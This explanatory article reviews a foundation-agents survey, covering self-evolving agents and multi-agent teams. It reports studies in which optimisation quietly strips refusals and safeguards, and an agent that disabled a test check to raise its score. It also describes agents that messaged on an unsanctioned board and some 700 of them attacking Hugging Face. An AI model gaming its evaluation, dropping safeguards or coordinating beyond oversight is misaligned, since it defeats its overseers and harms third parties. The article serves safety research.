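# Self-evolving agents and multi-agent systems in Bang Liu's foundation agents survey, and their risks

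## The survey and its argument for self-evolving agents

*Advances and Challenges in Foundation Agents* (2025), by Bang Liu, Xinfeng Li and colleagues, is a book-length survey of research on AI agents. An agent here is a system that uses a large language model, a neural network trained on large amounts of text, to observe its surroundings, make decisions and act towards a goal. The second part forecasts that agents will improve themselves, which the book calls self-evolution, so engineers will stop designing them by hand. The third part covers groups of agents that work together, compete or simulate a society. Both developments carry risks, because a system that alters itself can lose safeguards its designers put in, and a fault in one agent can spread to others it exchanges messages with.

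Liu submitted the first version, which had 47 authors, to the preprint server arXiv on 31 March 2025. He submitted a revised version on 2 August 2025, with Xinbing Liang as a 48th author. The March version, labelled "Work in progress", has about 190 pages before the bibliography and cites more than 1,400 works. Part I, by far the longest, divides the single agent into modules such as memory, perception, reward and action, and compares them with functions of the human brain. Part II covers self-evolution in about thirty pages, Part III covers multi-agent systems in another thirty, and Part IV covers safety.

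Liu and colleagues compare their book with eight earlier surveys, five of which already treated self-evolution as a primary topic, according to their table. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (2025), which followed in July 2025, covers only that topic and cites their book.

Liu is an associate professor in the Department of Computer Science and Operations Research at Université de Montréal. He also holds a Canada CIFAR AI Chair and is an associate academic member of Mila, the Quebec Artificial Intelligence Institute, according to Mila's profile page *Bang Liu*. He earned his doctorate at the University of Alberta in 2020. Mila's English page lists natural language processing, multimodal learning and AI for science among his interests.

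### Models, agents and workflows

Suppose someone wants help with a dinner for six, and one of the guests has a nut allergy. A language model on its own can produce a menu, but it cannot check the shop's stock or place an order. An agent built around the model can do both. The model's prompt is the written instructions it receives, such as the budget and the ban on nuts. A tool is a program the agent can call, such as the shop's search page or a calculator that scales recipes. The designer may also split the job into a workflow, a fixed arrangement of several model calls in which one proposes a menu, another checks it for nuts and another writes the shopping list.

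In their preface, Liu and colleagues compare language models to engines, and agents to the cars, boats and aeroplanes that people build around them. They argue that a model alone is not enough, and list things the models of early 2025 could not deliver by themselves, including complete plans for complex professional tasks and a long-term memory free of invented content. Unlike an engine, however, a language model can rewrite the prompts, workflow and tools of the agent it drives, and this difference matters most for Part II.

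Liu and colleagues call the complete system a "foundation agent", a term already used in *Position* (2024), a paper on machine decision-making. They define it as an autonomous system that perceives its environment, keeps learning from experience and reasons about actions that serve complex long-term goals. At step t, the agent receives an observation oₜ. A learning function L combines this with the previous mental state and the last action to give a new mental state, Mₜ = L(Mₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, oₜ). A reasoning function R then derives the next action, aₜ = R(Mₜ). The mental state holds memory, goals, reward signals, a model of the world and a rough counterpart of emotion. For the dinner planner, oₜ might be the news that the shop has run out of salmon, Mₜ the revised plan for the evening and aₜ an order for trout.

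Continual learning is therefore part of the definition, and few systems in early 2025 would have met it. The survey's own table comparing brains with language-model agents describes the agents as static after training. *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (2026) defines an agent more loosely, as an autonomous or semi-autonomous system with a large general-purpose model at its core and added machinery for memory, action and keeping track of its situation. It notes that a growing body of work frames agents as self-evolving, but its definition does not require self-evolution.

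### The argument of Part II

In the March 2025 version, Part II begins with history. Before deep learning, experts chose which features of the data a program should use, such as the edges and corners in a photograph. Neural networks then learned their own features, which made the hand-chosen ones obsolete. As the networks grew more complex, engineers automated part of the network design too. Automated machine learning (AutoML) programs select a learning algorithm and tune its settings. One branch of AutoML, neural architecture search, tries many network layouts and keeps those that score best.

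The survey argues that agents are at a stage machine learning has already passed, because developers still write agents' rules of behaviour and decision strategies by hand. It presents this as odd, since people build agents to save human effort, yet building them takes a great deal of it. The survey predicts outright that self-evolving systems will eventually replace all manually designed ones, but says only that this could put the development of agents into an "autonomous, self-sustaining loop". It gives no date for either. It also concedes that nobody had yet fully automated the self-evolution of agents, though it calls such automation necessary for future progress.

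Language models make the step from networks to agents plausible. Older optimisation methods mostly adjust numbers, but an agent consists largely of text and code. A language model can propose a new wording for a prompt or a new version of a tool, then use the results to propose another. It can do this even for commercial models whose internal parameters the user never sees. In the dinner example, an optimiser (the procedure that proposes changes) might use the guests' complaints to add a line about cooking times to the prompt. Whether the new line stays would depend on an evaluation function, such as the guests' ratings minus a penalty for cost.

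Liu and colleagues put scalability first among the three benefits they expect. An agent's performance depends heavily on its underlying model, which is costly to upgrade because it must be retrained on large data sets. Changing prompts, workflows and tools avoids this retraining, but each round of changes requires model calls of its own. In a later chapter, Liu and colleagues warn that random search over prompts can become prohibitively expensive for complex workflows. A weak underlying model also limits how much these changes can achieve.

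The survey also argues that automation should lower labour costs, though it gives no figure. Building an agent by hand takes skilled developers, who often start from scratch and have to master complex technical details. Automation could relieve them of much of this work. How much labour remains depends on the scoring, because anyone who wants a search to improve the dinner planner must first collect records of past dinners and decide what made them good.

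The remaining benefit in the survey is a likeness to natural intelligence. People improve through learning and adaptation, and the survey describes the same ability as a necessary step towards truly autonomous agents. This is an odd thing to call a benefit, because it will persuade only readers who already share a particular goal, agents that evolve "without direct human intervention". The survey also includes reservations. Its introduction calls human oversight essential, and its safety part reports a proposed "red line" against autonomous improvement.

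### Who makes the forecast

Liu is the first author and one of five corresponding authors, with Jian Pei, Qiang Yang, Xiaoliang Qi and Chenglin Wu. The title page lists him and fifteen others as major contributors but does not show who wrote which chapter. The survey introduces its forecast with "we argue", so the forecast is the group's claim.

Liu has also worked on self-evolving agents outside the survey. He co-authored AFlow, a system that automatically searches for good workflows, and chose the same theme for a talk on 31 July 2026, announced in City University of Hong Kong's *From Single Agent Evolution to Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026). In his abstract, he describes evolving a single agent and coordinating several as two ways agents can improve. He also introduces Programmatic Skill Networks, a framework in which agents continually acquire, repair and reorganise reusable skills. None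 of this commits Liu himself to the view that every hand-designed agent will disappear.

Eleven of the 47 authors on the survey's first version give their affiliation as MetaGPT, which is also the name of a software framework from the company DeepWisdom. In *MetaGPT*, Hong, Zhuge and colleagues (2023) gave language models the roles of product manager, architect, project manager, engineer and quality tester in a software firm. The product manager can search the web and the engineer can run code. The models work in a fixed order and pass on standard documents instead of chatting. Part II of the survey classes this as a workflow because its components follow a predetermined protocol. Six of the fifteen *MetaGPT* authors also co-wrote the survey, though Liu was not on the MetaGPT team.

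The overlap with *AFlow* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) is larger, with eleven of its fourteen authors, including Liu, also listed on the survey. The move from MetaGPT to AFlow follows the same course as the survey's argument. In 2023 the MetaGPT team copied human operating procedures into prompts by hand, and in 2024 several of the same people published AFlow, a program that searches for such arrangements. They know from experience how laborious the manual work is, but they also have a stake in the survey's forecast. When the survey presents AFlow as a notable example and "a kind of paradigm shift", eleven of its authors are assessing their own work.

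### How far the precedent reaches

The historical evidence for the forecast is mixed. Learned features did displace handmade ones in fields such as image recognition. Architecture search has a weaker record. Researchers at Google designed the transformer, the type of network that large language models use, by hand in 2017, and automated search has supplemented human designers rather than replaced them.

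A more serious difficulty is that AutoML still depends on engineers, who supply the data set, the measure of success and the building blocks for an architecture search. Their work shifted from designing networks to setting up searches. Workflow optimisation has the same form. Zhang and colleagues define the best workflow as the W that maximises G(W, T), where T is the task and G the evaluation function, and Liu and colleagues adopt essentially the same formula. The search does not produce T or G. AFlow starts from an evaluator, a data set and a set of ready-made operations such as "review and revise", and it keeps the language model fixed.

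Suppose the dinner planner's search scores workflows by price and guests' ratings, using past dinners at which nobody had an allergy. The nut check adds cost and never improves a rating, so the workflow scores better without it and the search is likely to delete it. A person has to notice that the score leaves out the safety of guests with allergies.

A self-sustaining loop would need software to take over the inputs that people now provide. The software would have to find new tasks when the old ones no longer separate good changes from bad, and its judgements of the results would have to match what people want even after many rounds of change. Progress would also have to continue after the easy improvements run out, which probably means that the optimiser has to improve too. Someone would have to pay for the computing unless the gains cover it. AutoML's success is weak evidence for any of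 this, because it searched within limits that engineers had set.

Language models are far more general than AutoML programs, which supports the forecast better than the historical analogy does. The model that rewrites a prompt can also write test cases or grade an answer, and Part II describes several methods in which a model acts as the judge. But someone has to check the judge, because Liu and colleagues say the quality of its grading depends on its instructions and on how well the model matches human preferences. They rate human feedback as the most intelligent form of evaluation, and then observe that the need for it "somewhat contradicts the goal of automated evolution".

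The survey's closing chapter is milder than the opening of Part II. It anticipates agents that evolve through interaction "with humans and data", which keeps people involved in the process. But the formal framework in the introductory chapter places the reward signals inside the agent's mental state, where they can change together with its goals, and does not require a single objective imposed from outside. Unlike an AutoML program, an agent built to this design could alter the measure by which engineers judge it, so its own reports of improvement would be poor evidence that it had become more useful to anyone else.

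## How an agent improves its prompts, workflows and tools, and how that goes wrong

The survey treats prompt optimisation as the base of self-evolution, and builds changes to workflows and tools on top of it. All of them repeat one cycle. The agent executes a task with its current prompt, an evaluation function scores the result, and an optimiser updates the prompt. A task T consists of a query Q and, where one exists, a correct answer. The best prompt is the P that maximises

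E[eval(exe(Q, P), T)]

Here exe(Q, P) is the model's output for the query with that prompt, eval is that output's score, and E is the average over all the tasks the agent will meet. Nobody can compute that average, because most of those tasks haven't happened yet, so the optimiser maximises the average over a sample instead.

The score can come from a benchmark, a language model or a person. A benchmark compares outputs with known answers or fixed rules, which takes few resources, but it is useful only as far as it matches what people want. Models and people can also judge work that has no single right answer. Feedback can be a number, a written comment or a ranking. The optimiser can use a number, such as 41 out of 50, to rank prompts, but a reliable number takes many samples and does not identify the fault. A written comment, such as "the prompt makes the model misread sarcasm", does identify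 it if the judge is capable enough. For a ranking, the judge only has to pick the better of two outputs, which is useful when nobody can define an absolute scale.

The simplest way to update a prompt is random search. The optimiser writes several prompts, keeps the top scorers and has a model vary them, without looking at why the others failed. Methods such as TextGrad have a model read the failures and describe what to change. The survey calls these descriptions textual "gradients", after the derivatives that show in which direction to adjust a neural network's parameters. The analogy is loose, because even a small step in the suggested direction may not raise the score. Bayesian optimisation reduces the number of model calls. It fits a surrogate model, a statistical predictor of scores that takes little compute, to the prompts already tested, then tries only new prompts that look promising.

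An agent can run this cycle offline, on a curated data set before release, or online, while people are using it. Offline improvement gives engineers a fixed version to test before anyone uses it. According to the survey, it is also more stable, but it adapts more slowly and is more likely to overfit if the data lack variety. Frequent online updates, the survey says, "may introduce instability or drift". Research is nevertheless moving towards online improvement, and *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* points to new benchmarks that measure how well agents learn from experience during deployment.

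### A film-review classifier

One of the survey's examples is a prompt that tells a model to classify film reviews as positive or negative. Suppose an optimiser tests eight prompts on 50 reviews in each of five rounds. That takes 8 × 50 × 5 = 2,000 model calls, not counting the calls that write new prompts.

Suppose all eight prompts are equally good and classify 80% of reviews correctly. Each prompt's score on 50 reviews has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 50), or about 5.7 percentage points. If the prompts' errors are independent, the best of the eight will score about 88% on average, and the optimiser will record a false gain of eight points. If nothing improves in the later rounds either, the highest of all 40 scores will be about 91%, and a chart of the best score so far will still rise. Prompts tested on the same reviews tend to share mistakes, which makes the effect smaller. Retesting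 the winner on 1,000 fresh reviews would expose the false gain, because the standard error would be only 1.3 points.

A larger sample doesn't help when the objective omits a requirement, as it did with the dinner planner's nut check. Suppose the website's owner wants a moderator to see any review that threatens a person, and one of the 50 reviews does. A prompt that includes this instruction sends the threat to the moderator, which the evaluation function counts as a wrong answer, so the prompt scores 41 out of 50, or 82%. An otherwise identical prompt without the instruction labels the threat "negative" and scores 84%. An optimiser that maximises accuracy will drop the instruction. Subtracting a penalty for the share of threats missed would reverse the choice if the penalty's weight were above 0.02, but only because the test set contains a threat.

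### Searching for workflows

AFlow extends the search from one prompt to a whole workflow. Each node is a call to a language model, with its own prompt, output format and temperature (a setting for how random the output is). The edges determine the order in which the nodes run and under what conditions. Zhang and colleagues represent the edges as code, which can express loops and conditions more easily than a plain graph. They fix the model, temperature and output format, so the search changes only the prompts and the code.

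AFlow uses a variant of Monte Carlo tree search, which grows a tree of options and runs more trials on the branches that have done well. Every point on the tree is a complete workflow. Each round, AFlow selects an earlier workflow to modify. It spreads a fifth of the selection probability evenly over the candidates and weights the rest towards high scores, so even the blank starting template can still be selected. A language model then reads which earlier changes to that workflow helped or hurt, and makes one more change. AFlow runs the new workflow five times on a set of validation problems and stores the result with the workflow it came from. It stops after 20 rounds, or sooner if the top scores stop rising.

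In the original 2024 experiments, AFlow's workflows averaged 80.3% on six benchmarks of mathematics, coding and question answering, with GPT-4o-mini running them. The best hand-designed method averaged 76.0%, and asking the model directly averaged 72.8%. The 5.7% improvement that Zhang and colleagues report is relative, and amounts to 4.3 points. They measured it on held-out problems, which rules out a lucky winner like the one in the film-review example, but some of the margins are small. On the coding benchmark HumanEval, the difference between 94.7% and 91.6% is about four problems out of 131. The workflows are also tuned to the model they were made for. A workflow that AFlow found with DeepSeek-V2.5 scored only 90.8% on HumanEval when GPT-4o-mini ran it. *HierFlow* (2026) still uses a light form of AFlow's tree search to write code for each sub-task.

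*Automated Design of Agentic Systems* (ADAS; Hu, Lu and Clune, 2024) gives the optimiser more freedom. Its "meta-agent", a language model that programs entire agents, reads an archive of earlier agents and their scores, describes a new idea, writes it as code and checks twice that it is novel. If the code fails, the meta-agent gets up to five attempts to repair it. The new agent and its score then join the archive, even if the score is poor, because later designs may borrow from it. On a set of visual puzzles, the best agent combined three ideas from the fifth, eleventh and twelfth rounds. Compared with hand-designed agents, the agents produced this way scored 13.6 points out of 100 higher on a reading test and 14.4% higher on a mathematics test.

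Zhang and colleagues got a much worse result from ADAS, whose agents averaged 67.2%, below a plain call to the same model. They blame its search, which keeps past designs in a simple list instead of a tree. But they were comparing ADAS with their own system, so the gap may partly reflect how well each team tuned its own method. ADAS also costs more. The survey puts a session at about $300, while *Designing Domain-Specific Agents via Hierarchical Task Abstraction Mechanism* (2025) puts one AFlow run at about $44. The tasks and models differ, so the comparison is rough.

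Both systems maximise performance. Hu and colleagues list safety, cost and speed among the objectives an evaluation function could include, but they leave safety out of the score in their own experiments.

### Making tools

An agent can also write new tools. In a method the survey calls ToolMakers, a model proposes a Python function based on three worked examples, tests it on three more, and corrects errors. It then wraps the function with instructions for use, so that the agent can call it in later tasks.

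Three tests can show that a function works on ordinary input, but they reveal little about how it handles hostile input. A function that unpacks compressed files will pass even if a malicious archive could make it overwrite files elsewhere on the computer. Once the function is in the agent's library, every later task that calls it is exposed to the flaw.

### Misevolution

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, looked for this kind of damage in existing systems. They define misevolution as self-evolution that deviates in unintended ways and leads to undesirable or harmful outcomes. This can happen without an attacker interfering. They tested four routes to misevolution, in which the agent changes its model, memory, tools or workflow.

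For the workflow test, Shao and colleagues ran AFlow for 20 rounds on HumanEval with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, and accuracy on the validation problems rose from 81.6% to 93.3%. They tested the agent before and after optimisation on RedCode-Gen, a set of 160 requests for malicious code. The refusal rate fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, and the share of successful attacks rose from 54.4% to 83.1%. The new workflow looked harmless, since it only generated three answers and used an "ensemble" node to choose among them. In the case they examined, this node chose the most detailed answer, which for a malware request was also the most dangerous. HumanEval contains no malware requests, so refusing them could not affect the score that guided the search. This was a single optimisation of a model that already complied with most of the requests, so the size of the drop in refusals may differ for other models.

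For the model route, the main system was Absolute-Zero, in which a language model generates coding problems and trains on its attempts to solve them. All four versions became less safe, with scores dropping 4.5 to 7.8 points on HarmBench, a set of 400 harmful requests. In the two versions built for coding, refusal rates for malware requests fell from 31.3% to 0.6% and from 32.5% to 5.0%. SEAgent, which operates a computer and trains on increasingly difficult tasks, completed 55.3% of unsafe tasks after evolution, up from 39.5%, though it improved on tasks involving the "prove you are human" checks on websites.

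Memory can do similar damage without retraining. The coding agent SE-Agent summarised lessons from 50 software-repair problems over three rounds. With these lessons in its prompt, it solved 60% of the problems instead of 46%, but its refusal rate for malware requests fell from 99.4% to 54.4%.

Shao and colleagues also gave seven models invented records of past successes and failures in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. In one record, refunds had satisfied customers 99.5% of the time and explanations of policy only 2%. When a customer then asked about the exchange policy, the agent issued a refund. In one run, Gemini 2.5 Pro acted unsafely in 39 of the 40 cases and GPT-5 in 14, while no model did so without the records. The researchers made the records lopsided on purpose, so these rates show how far models will follow bad evidence but are weak evidence of how often an agent would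 collect such records itself. In a simulation closer to real use, with 100 customer conversations, the agent stayed safe until it granted one unreasonable refund, received a high rating and began to favour refunds.

To test tool creation and reuse, the researchers gave 25 pairs of tasks to agents built on eight models. In each pair, the first task invited the agent to write a tool, and the second made careless reuse of that tool dangerous. On average, the agents behaved unsafely in 65.5% of cases, ranging from 56% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 76% for GPT-4o. Agents were worse at vetting other people's code. Shao and colleagues created 371 samples by hiding malicious code in popular software projects, then asked agents to turn them into tools. The highest refusal rate of any model was 7.28%.

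The table gives one result for each route, together with the effect of the fix the researchers tried. Higher figures are safer.

| Route | Measure | Before | After | With fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Absolute-Zero (7B base model), safe responses on HarmBench | 64.0% | 59.5% | 62.75% |
| Memory | SE-Agent, refusals on RedCode-Gen | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Tools | Qwen3-235B, refusals of malicious projects | – | 7.28% | 69.0% |
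| Workflow | AFlow, refusals on RedCode-Gen | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |

To fix the model, the researchers trained it further on 1,000 pairs of safe and unsafe answers. The other fixes they tried were extra instructions. One told the agent to use memories "for reference only", and it did not reduce SE-Agent's success at software repair. Another asked the agent to refuse projects it found unsafe. In AFlow's workflow, the researchers told the ensemble node to avoid harmful answers, but most of the damage remained. Either the instruction was too weak, or the ensemble node was only part of the cause. For tools that agents write themselves, the paper proposes a security scan, plus a second check each time a tool is reused, but the researchers tested neither.

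Shao and colleagues suggest three shared causes: safety training may be shallow enough for later changes to erode it, agents trust outside code and their own past too readily, and repeated feedback strengthens their focus on finishing the task. Only the first has some experimental support, from a follow-up on one 7B coding model. After the model trained on problems it had made itself, none of them harmful, its share of safe responses on HarmBench fell from 70.5% to 63.5%. Ordinary training on its correct solutions alone lowered the share further, to 52.25%. The researchers take this as a sign that pressure to perform is a primary cause, but the results more clearly show that harmless data can erode safety under two different training methods.

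They acknowledge that they did not test for wasted resources or growing social bias, that realistic interactive tests are still lacking, and that they have no single safety framework for such different agents.

In version 1.5 of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, from February 2026, Liu, Yu and colleagues repeated the memory and tool tests on newer models and reported results for eleven. This is not an independent replication, because the report and much of the 2025 work come from Shanghai AI Laboratory and the two teams overlap. After reading the skewed memories, ten of the eleven models acted unsafely in 90% to 100% of the customer-service cases, compared with 0% to 10% before. The sales results are weaker evidence of the memories' effect, because the same ten models were already unsafe in 40% to 80% of cases without any memories. Claude Sonnet 4.5 stayed at 0% in all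 four fields, which shows that a model can read such records without copying them.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 did much worse with tools. It reused its own tools unsafely in 40% of cases and accepted 86.19% of the malicious projects. Across all models, unsafe reuse ranged from 24% to 56% and acceptance of malicious projects from 82% to 95%. Liu, Yu and colleagues conclude that safety reminders cannot prevent misevolution. Their memory results support this, since GPT-5.2 remained unsafe in every customer-service case despite a reminder. But the conclusion is too broad for malicious projects, where a reminder cut acceptance from 94.99% to 2.68% for Gemini 3 Pro and from 86.19% to 3.14% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, although it barely affected three other models.

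The same report includes a case in which self-modification did no harm. Agents spent 48 hours on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and could rewrite the file that holds their core instructions. The researchers gave one agent's rewritten file to four models and tested each with 30 attacks that hid instructions in web pages. No model became more vulnerable, and the share of attacks that succeeded against Qwen3-32B fell from 53% to 33%. This may be because about a third of the site's most popular posts discussed safety, and evolution can preserve caution when an agent's experience happens to favour it.

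### Gaming the evaluation

The evaluation function in the tests above mostly left out safety. An agent that changes itself can also exploit the evaluation directly. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Jenny Zhang, Shengran Hu and colleagues, 2025) presents a coding agent that rewrites its own program and keeps an archive of its versions. Its success rate rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a set of real software-repair tasks, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, a test in several programming languages. In a separate experiment, one version earned a high score by disabling a check instead of fixing the fault it was meant to detect.

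Training can make this more likely. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI studied versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of one run of reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score. The run included no safety training. They taught each version that its grader favoured one behaviour and its users or developers another. Later versions more often chose the behaviour the grader favoured. The result comes from one run of one model, and it concerns changes to the model itself, not to a prompt. But developers also use reinforcement learning to train the models that rewrite prompts and workflows, and those models could bring a tendency to please the grader into the search even when nobody retrains the agent.

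## How agents are joined into teams and societies, and how that goes wrong

Part III of the survey turns from single agents to multi-agent systems, groups of agents that exchange messages. It overlaps somewhat with Part II, since a workflow that AFlow finds may already have one model call write an answer and another review it. Liu and colleagues list AFlow again in Part III as a way to search for good communication patterns. The designer of a multi-agent system has to decide its purpose, its members, who can message whom, and how the group makes decisions. MetaGPT, the simulated software firm, is one example of how to make these four choices.

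### Purpose and members

Liu and colleagues sort multi-agent systems by their goals and rules. In collaborative task solving, agents share a goal and follow set stages, as MetaGPT's agents do when they turn a customer's request into tested code. In strategic learning, agents with partly conflicting goals play a game, such as haggling over a price. In modelling and simulation, agents act like people in a hospital, market or social network, and researchers watch how the whole population behaves. What counts as a failure depends on the system's purpose. Lying well helps an agent in a game of deception, but it would make MetaGPT's test reports worthless.

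Identical agents mainly save time by working on parts of a job in parallel. Agents can also differ in persona, what they can observe, or what they can do. According to the survey, most systems with mixed agents vary the persona. For example, MetaGPT's product manager and engineer can both write documents, but the product manager writes a list of requirements and the engineer writes code.

But a persona is mostly a different prompt, so when one model plays all five roles, the tester may have the same blind spots as the engineer whose code it tests.

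### Who may talk to whom

A multi-agent system's topology is the pattern of which agents can message which others. In a centralised topology, one coordinator collects information and directs the other agents, which keeps them all working from the same plan but makes the coordinator a bottleneck. A layered topology passes work down through levels or stages. Liu and colleagues put MetaGPT in this class and say such structures are easier to debug. In a decentralised topology, agents talk directly to their peers. The group can keep working if it loses any one agent, but its members need a way to agree on the state of the work.

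If every agent can message every other, a group of n agents has n(n − 1)/2 links. The number of links grows much faster than the group: 5 agents have 10 links, 50 have 1,225 and 1,000 have 499,500. MetaGPT's five agents, working strictly in order, need only four handovers. A coordinator with 999 subordinates needs only 999 links, but it may have to read messages from every subordinate.

MetaGPT's agents exchange standard documents, which are easier to interpret and check than free conversation, though conversation carries more nuance. The survey also describes protocols that would let agents from different developers communicate. Anthropic's Model Context Protocol, which connects agents to tools and data, fixes the message format in advance. Agora instead lets agents write new protocols in plain language and share them.

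Some systems change their own topology. DyLAN scores each agent's contribution and re-forms the team during the task, and GPTSwarm strengthens or weakens links based on feedback about results. Liu and colleagues say these methods are expensive and usually suit only one kind of task. Like AFlow's search, these methods can also remove a safeguard that the feedback does not reward.

### Who decides

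Groups can leave the decision to one agent or decide collectively. The survey calls the first approach "dictatorial" and finds it in MetaGPT. In RECONCILE, agents discuss a question over several rounds and then vote, giving more weight to confident answers. In Multi-Agent Debate, agents argue against each other until a judge decides.

In support of groups, Liu and colleagues appeal to the "Wisdom of Crowds", the idea that diverse, independent agents often decide better than a lone expert. Suppose five agents answer a yes-or-no question, and each is right 70% of the time. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least three are right is

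10(0.7³)(0.3²) + 5(0.7⁴)(0.3) + 0.7⁵ = 0.837

so a majority vote raises accuracy from 70% to 83.7%. If all five make the same errors, the vote stays at 70% and costs five times as much. If they move together on half of the questions and err independently on the rest, it reaches 76.8%. Voting can also do harm. Five independent agents that are each right 40% of the time reach only 31.7%.

Copies of one model are unlikely to fully satisfy the independence condition, because they have the same training and tend to misread the same things. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a mistake that a large group of OpenAI's agents made in July 2026. They believed an automatic scorer would read the record of their work and fail them for cheating, but OpenAI had not installed such a check. A vote among these agents would probably have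 confirmed the error. They had read the same paper and were also talking to each other, so we can't tell from this case which errors came from the model and which the agents copied, or how common either kind is in general.

Discussion itself can make agents' judgments less independent. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a case in which criticism from peers suppressed a correct minority view. In another case, agents later in a sequence committed to a confident probability without checking whether the earlier agents' evidence had any substance. MetaGPT's order of work can lead to the same failure. If the product manager misunderstands the customer, the tester can approve the wrong program because the code meets the requirements.

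The "Wisdom of Crowds" therefore supports only some of the groups in the survey. It is a good argument for combining models that were trained differently and answer before they confer, but a weak one for using five personas of one model or for debates in which weaker agents defer to stronger ones. The survey reports such deference in a method called Formal Debate.

### Teams compared with single agents

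Liu and colleagues write that a coordinated group "can achieve better results than any single agent operating independently". They cite CoELA, whose agents were 40% more efficient than traditional planning methods at moving objects in a simulated world. But this comparison does not show that several language-model agents do better than a single one.

According to the survey's chapter on topology, coordination overhead tends to grow faster than the number of agents, and many limited tasks probably have an optimal group size beyond which performance levels off or falls. The chapter gives no figure for that size. According to the chapter on evaluation, nobody yet has a good way to decide which requests need a group at all.

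*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single agent with four team designs, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks, for 260 combinations in all. Every design had the same tools, prompts and computing resources, because a team could otherwise win by using more compute. In the independent design, agents work alone and a program joins their outputs. The centralised design has a coordinator, the decentralised design has peers that debate, and the hybrid has a coordinator and some direct messages between workers.

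On average, the teams did 0.3% worse than a single agent, but the results varied widely. The table gives the single agent's success rate and the relative change with the best and worst team designs.

| Task | Single agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | Centralised, +80.8% | Independent, +57% |
| Web research | 31.8% | Decentralised, +9.2% | Independent, −35% |
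| Office tasks | 62.9% | Decentralised, +5.6% | Independent, −11% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | Independent, +1.7% | Centralised, −19.2% |
| Software repair | 52.2% | Hybrid, −2.1% | Independent, −14.9% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | Hybrid, −39.1% | Independent, −70.0% |

Financial analysis is easy to divide among agents. One can study regulation, another company filings and a third operations, and the coordinator then combines their findings. In the Minecraft tasks, each step depends on the one before. A single agent looks up a recipe, moves the materials and crafts the object. The team unnecessarily assigned separate agents to find the recipe and check the inventory, and used up its budget on messages. Performance on software repair, the task closest to MetaGPT's work, fell slightly with every team design.

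The teams needed between 1.6 and 6.2 times as many tokens, the units of text that models process, to match a single agent's performance. They also tended to lose their advantage once a single agent could solve more than about 45% of the tasks. If that pattern continues, teams will add less as models improve. But the experiment used teams of at most four agents, built on GPT-5 and other models that developers have since surpassed, so it provides little evidence about large groups of current models.

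Kim and colleagues also report that independent teams amplified errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for centralised teams. These figures estimate the extra work that coordination failures caused. The number of failed tasks rose far less, by about 1.1 to 1.3 times. The results for independent teams do not contradict the voting example, because the program that joined their outputs did not compare answers or take a vote.

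The same experiment partly provides the selection method that the survey calls for. A statistical model, using features such as the number of tools and the single agent's success rate, picked the best design for 87% of the combinations held out from fitting. It predicted the scores themselves much less accurately, explaining only about 37% of their variation.

*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports that teams of agents building web applications used the fewest tokens per agent when they had about eight agents. In larger teams, both tokens per agent and total tokens rose. This supports the survey's warning, but the team size that uses the fewest tokens per agent may not produce the best software or have the lowest total cost.

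For *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025), by Cemri and colleagues, experts first examined 150 tasks in five open-source systems and identified 14 types of failure, according to *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025). *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) reports that the data set has since grown to more than 1,600 annotated records from seven systems, including ChatDev, another simulated software firm. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) gives the proportions from an analysis of more than 200 records. Faults in the specification, such as ambiguous prompts or badly defined roles, accounted for about 42% of failures, misalignment between agents for 37% and poor checking for 21%.

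Clearer roles and better coordination did not fix these failures in the original experiments. Cemri and colleagues argue that better models will not be enough either, because an organisation of capable people can still fail if it is badly structured. They were judging the systems of 2025, and the proportions do not measure how often current systems fail.

### Simulated societies

The survey's warning about size applies to tasks, whereas a simulation of a society needs a large population because researchers want to see what many interacting agents do together. Project Sid put more than 1,000 agents into Minecraft. Agents that began with the same persona and abilities took on different roles, such as gathering food or making weapons. They followed collective rules, changed them through democratic procedures and spread religious ideas. The survey says these roles "emerged naturally", but language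 models are trained on a great deal of text about towns, elections and religions, so imitation may explain much of this behavior.

OASIS simulates social media with up to a million agents. The agents followed prevailing opinions, even irrational ones, and repeated contact pushed groups towards more extreme views. In the party game Werewolf, a few players are secretly werewolves and the others try to identify them. Over repeated rounds, agents playing villagers learned to form alliances, and those playing werewolves got better at deceiving others by sowing confusion.

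Liu and colleagues mostly present these results as achievements. They credit Project Sid's society with better organisation and less conflict, and they describe the Werewolf agents' behaviour as sophisticated. They value OASIS for showing how opinions spread. However, the herd behaviour in OASIS is hard to reconcile with their statement, in the same chapter, that collective intelligence can help overcome "groupthink".

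The survey's safety part treats deception between agents as a threat. Competing agents may spread false information, exploit weaknesses in a rival's strategy, overload the rival with requests or collude. Cooperating agents may accidentally leak private data or pass on errors. An attacker who controls one agent may be able to compromise the rest, and delayed updates may leave agents working from different information. For example, MetaGPT's engineer agent might still be coding from a design that the architect agent has already replaced.

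### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability, and intended them to work in isolation. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research investigated what followed. About 1,200 agents communicated on an unsanctioned message board and posted more than 70,000 messages and files there. Around 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. OpenAI called METR's count of the attackers accurate, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the model mainly responsible was an internal research prototype that the company did not intend to release.

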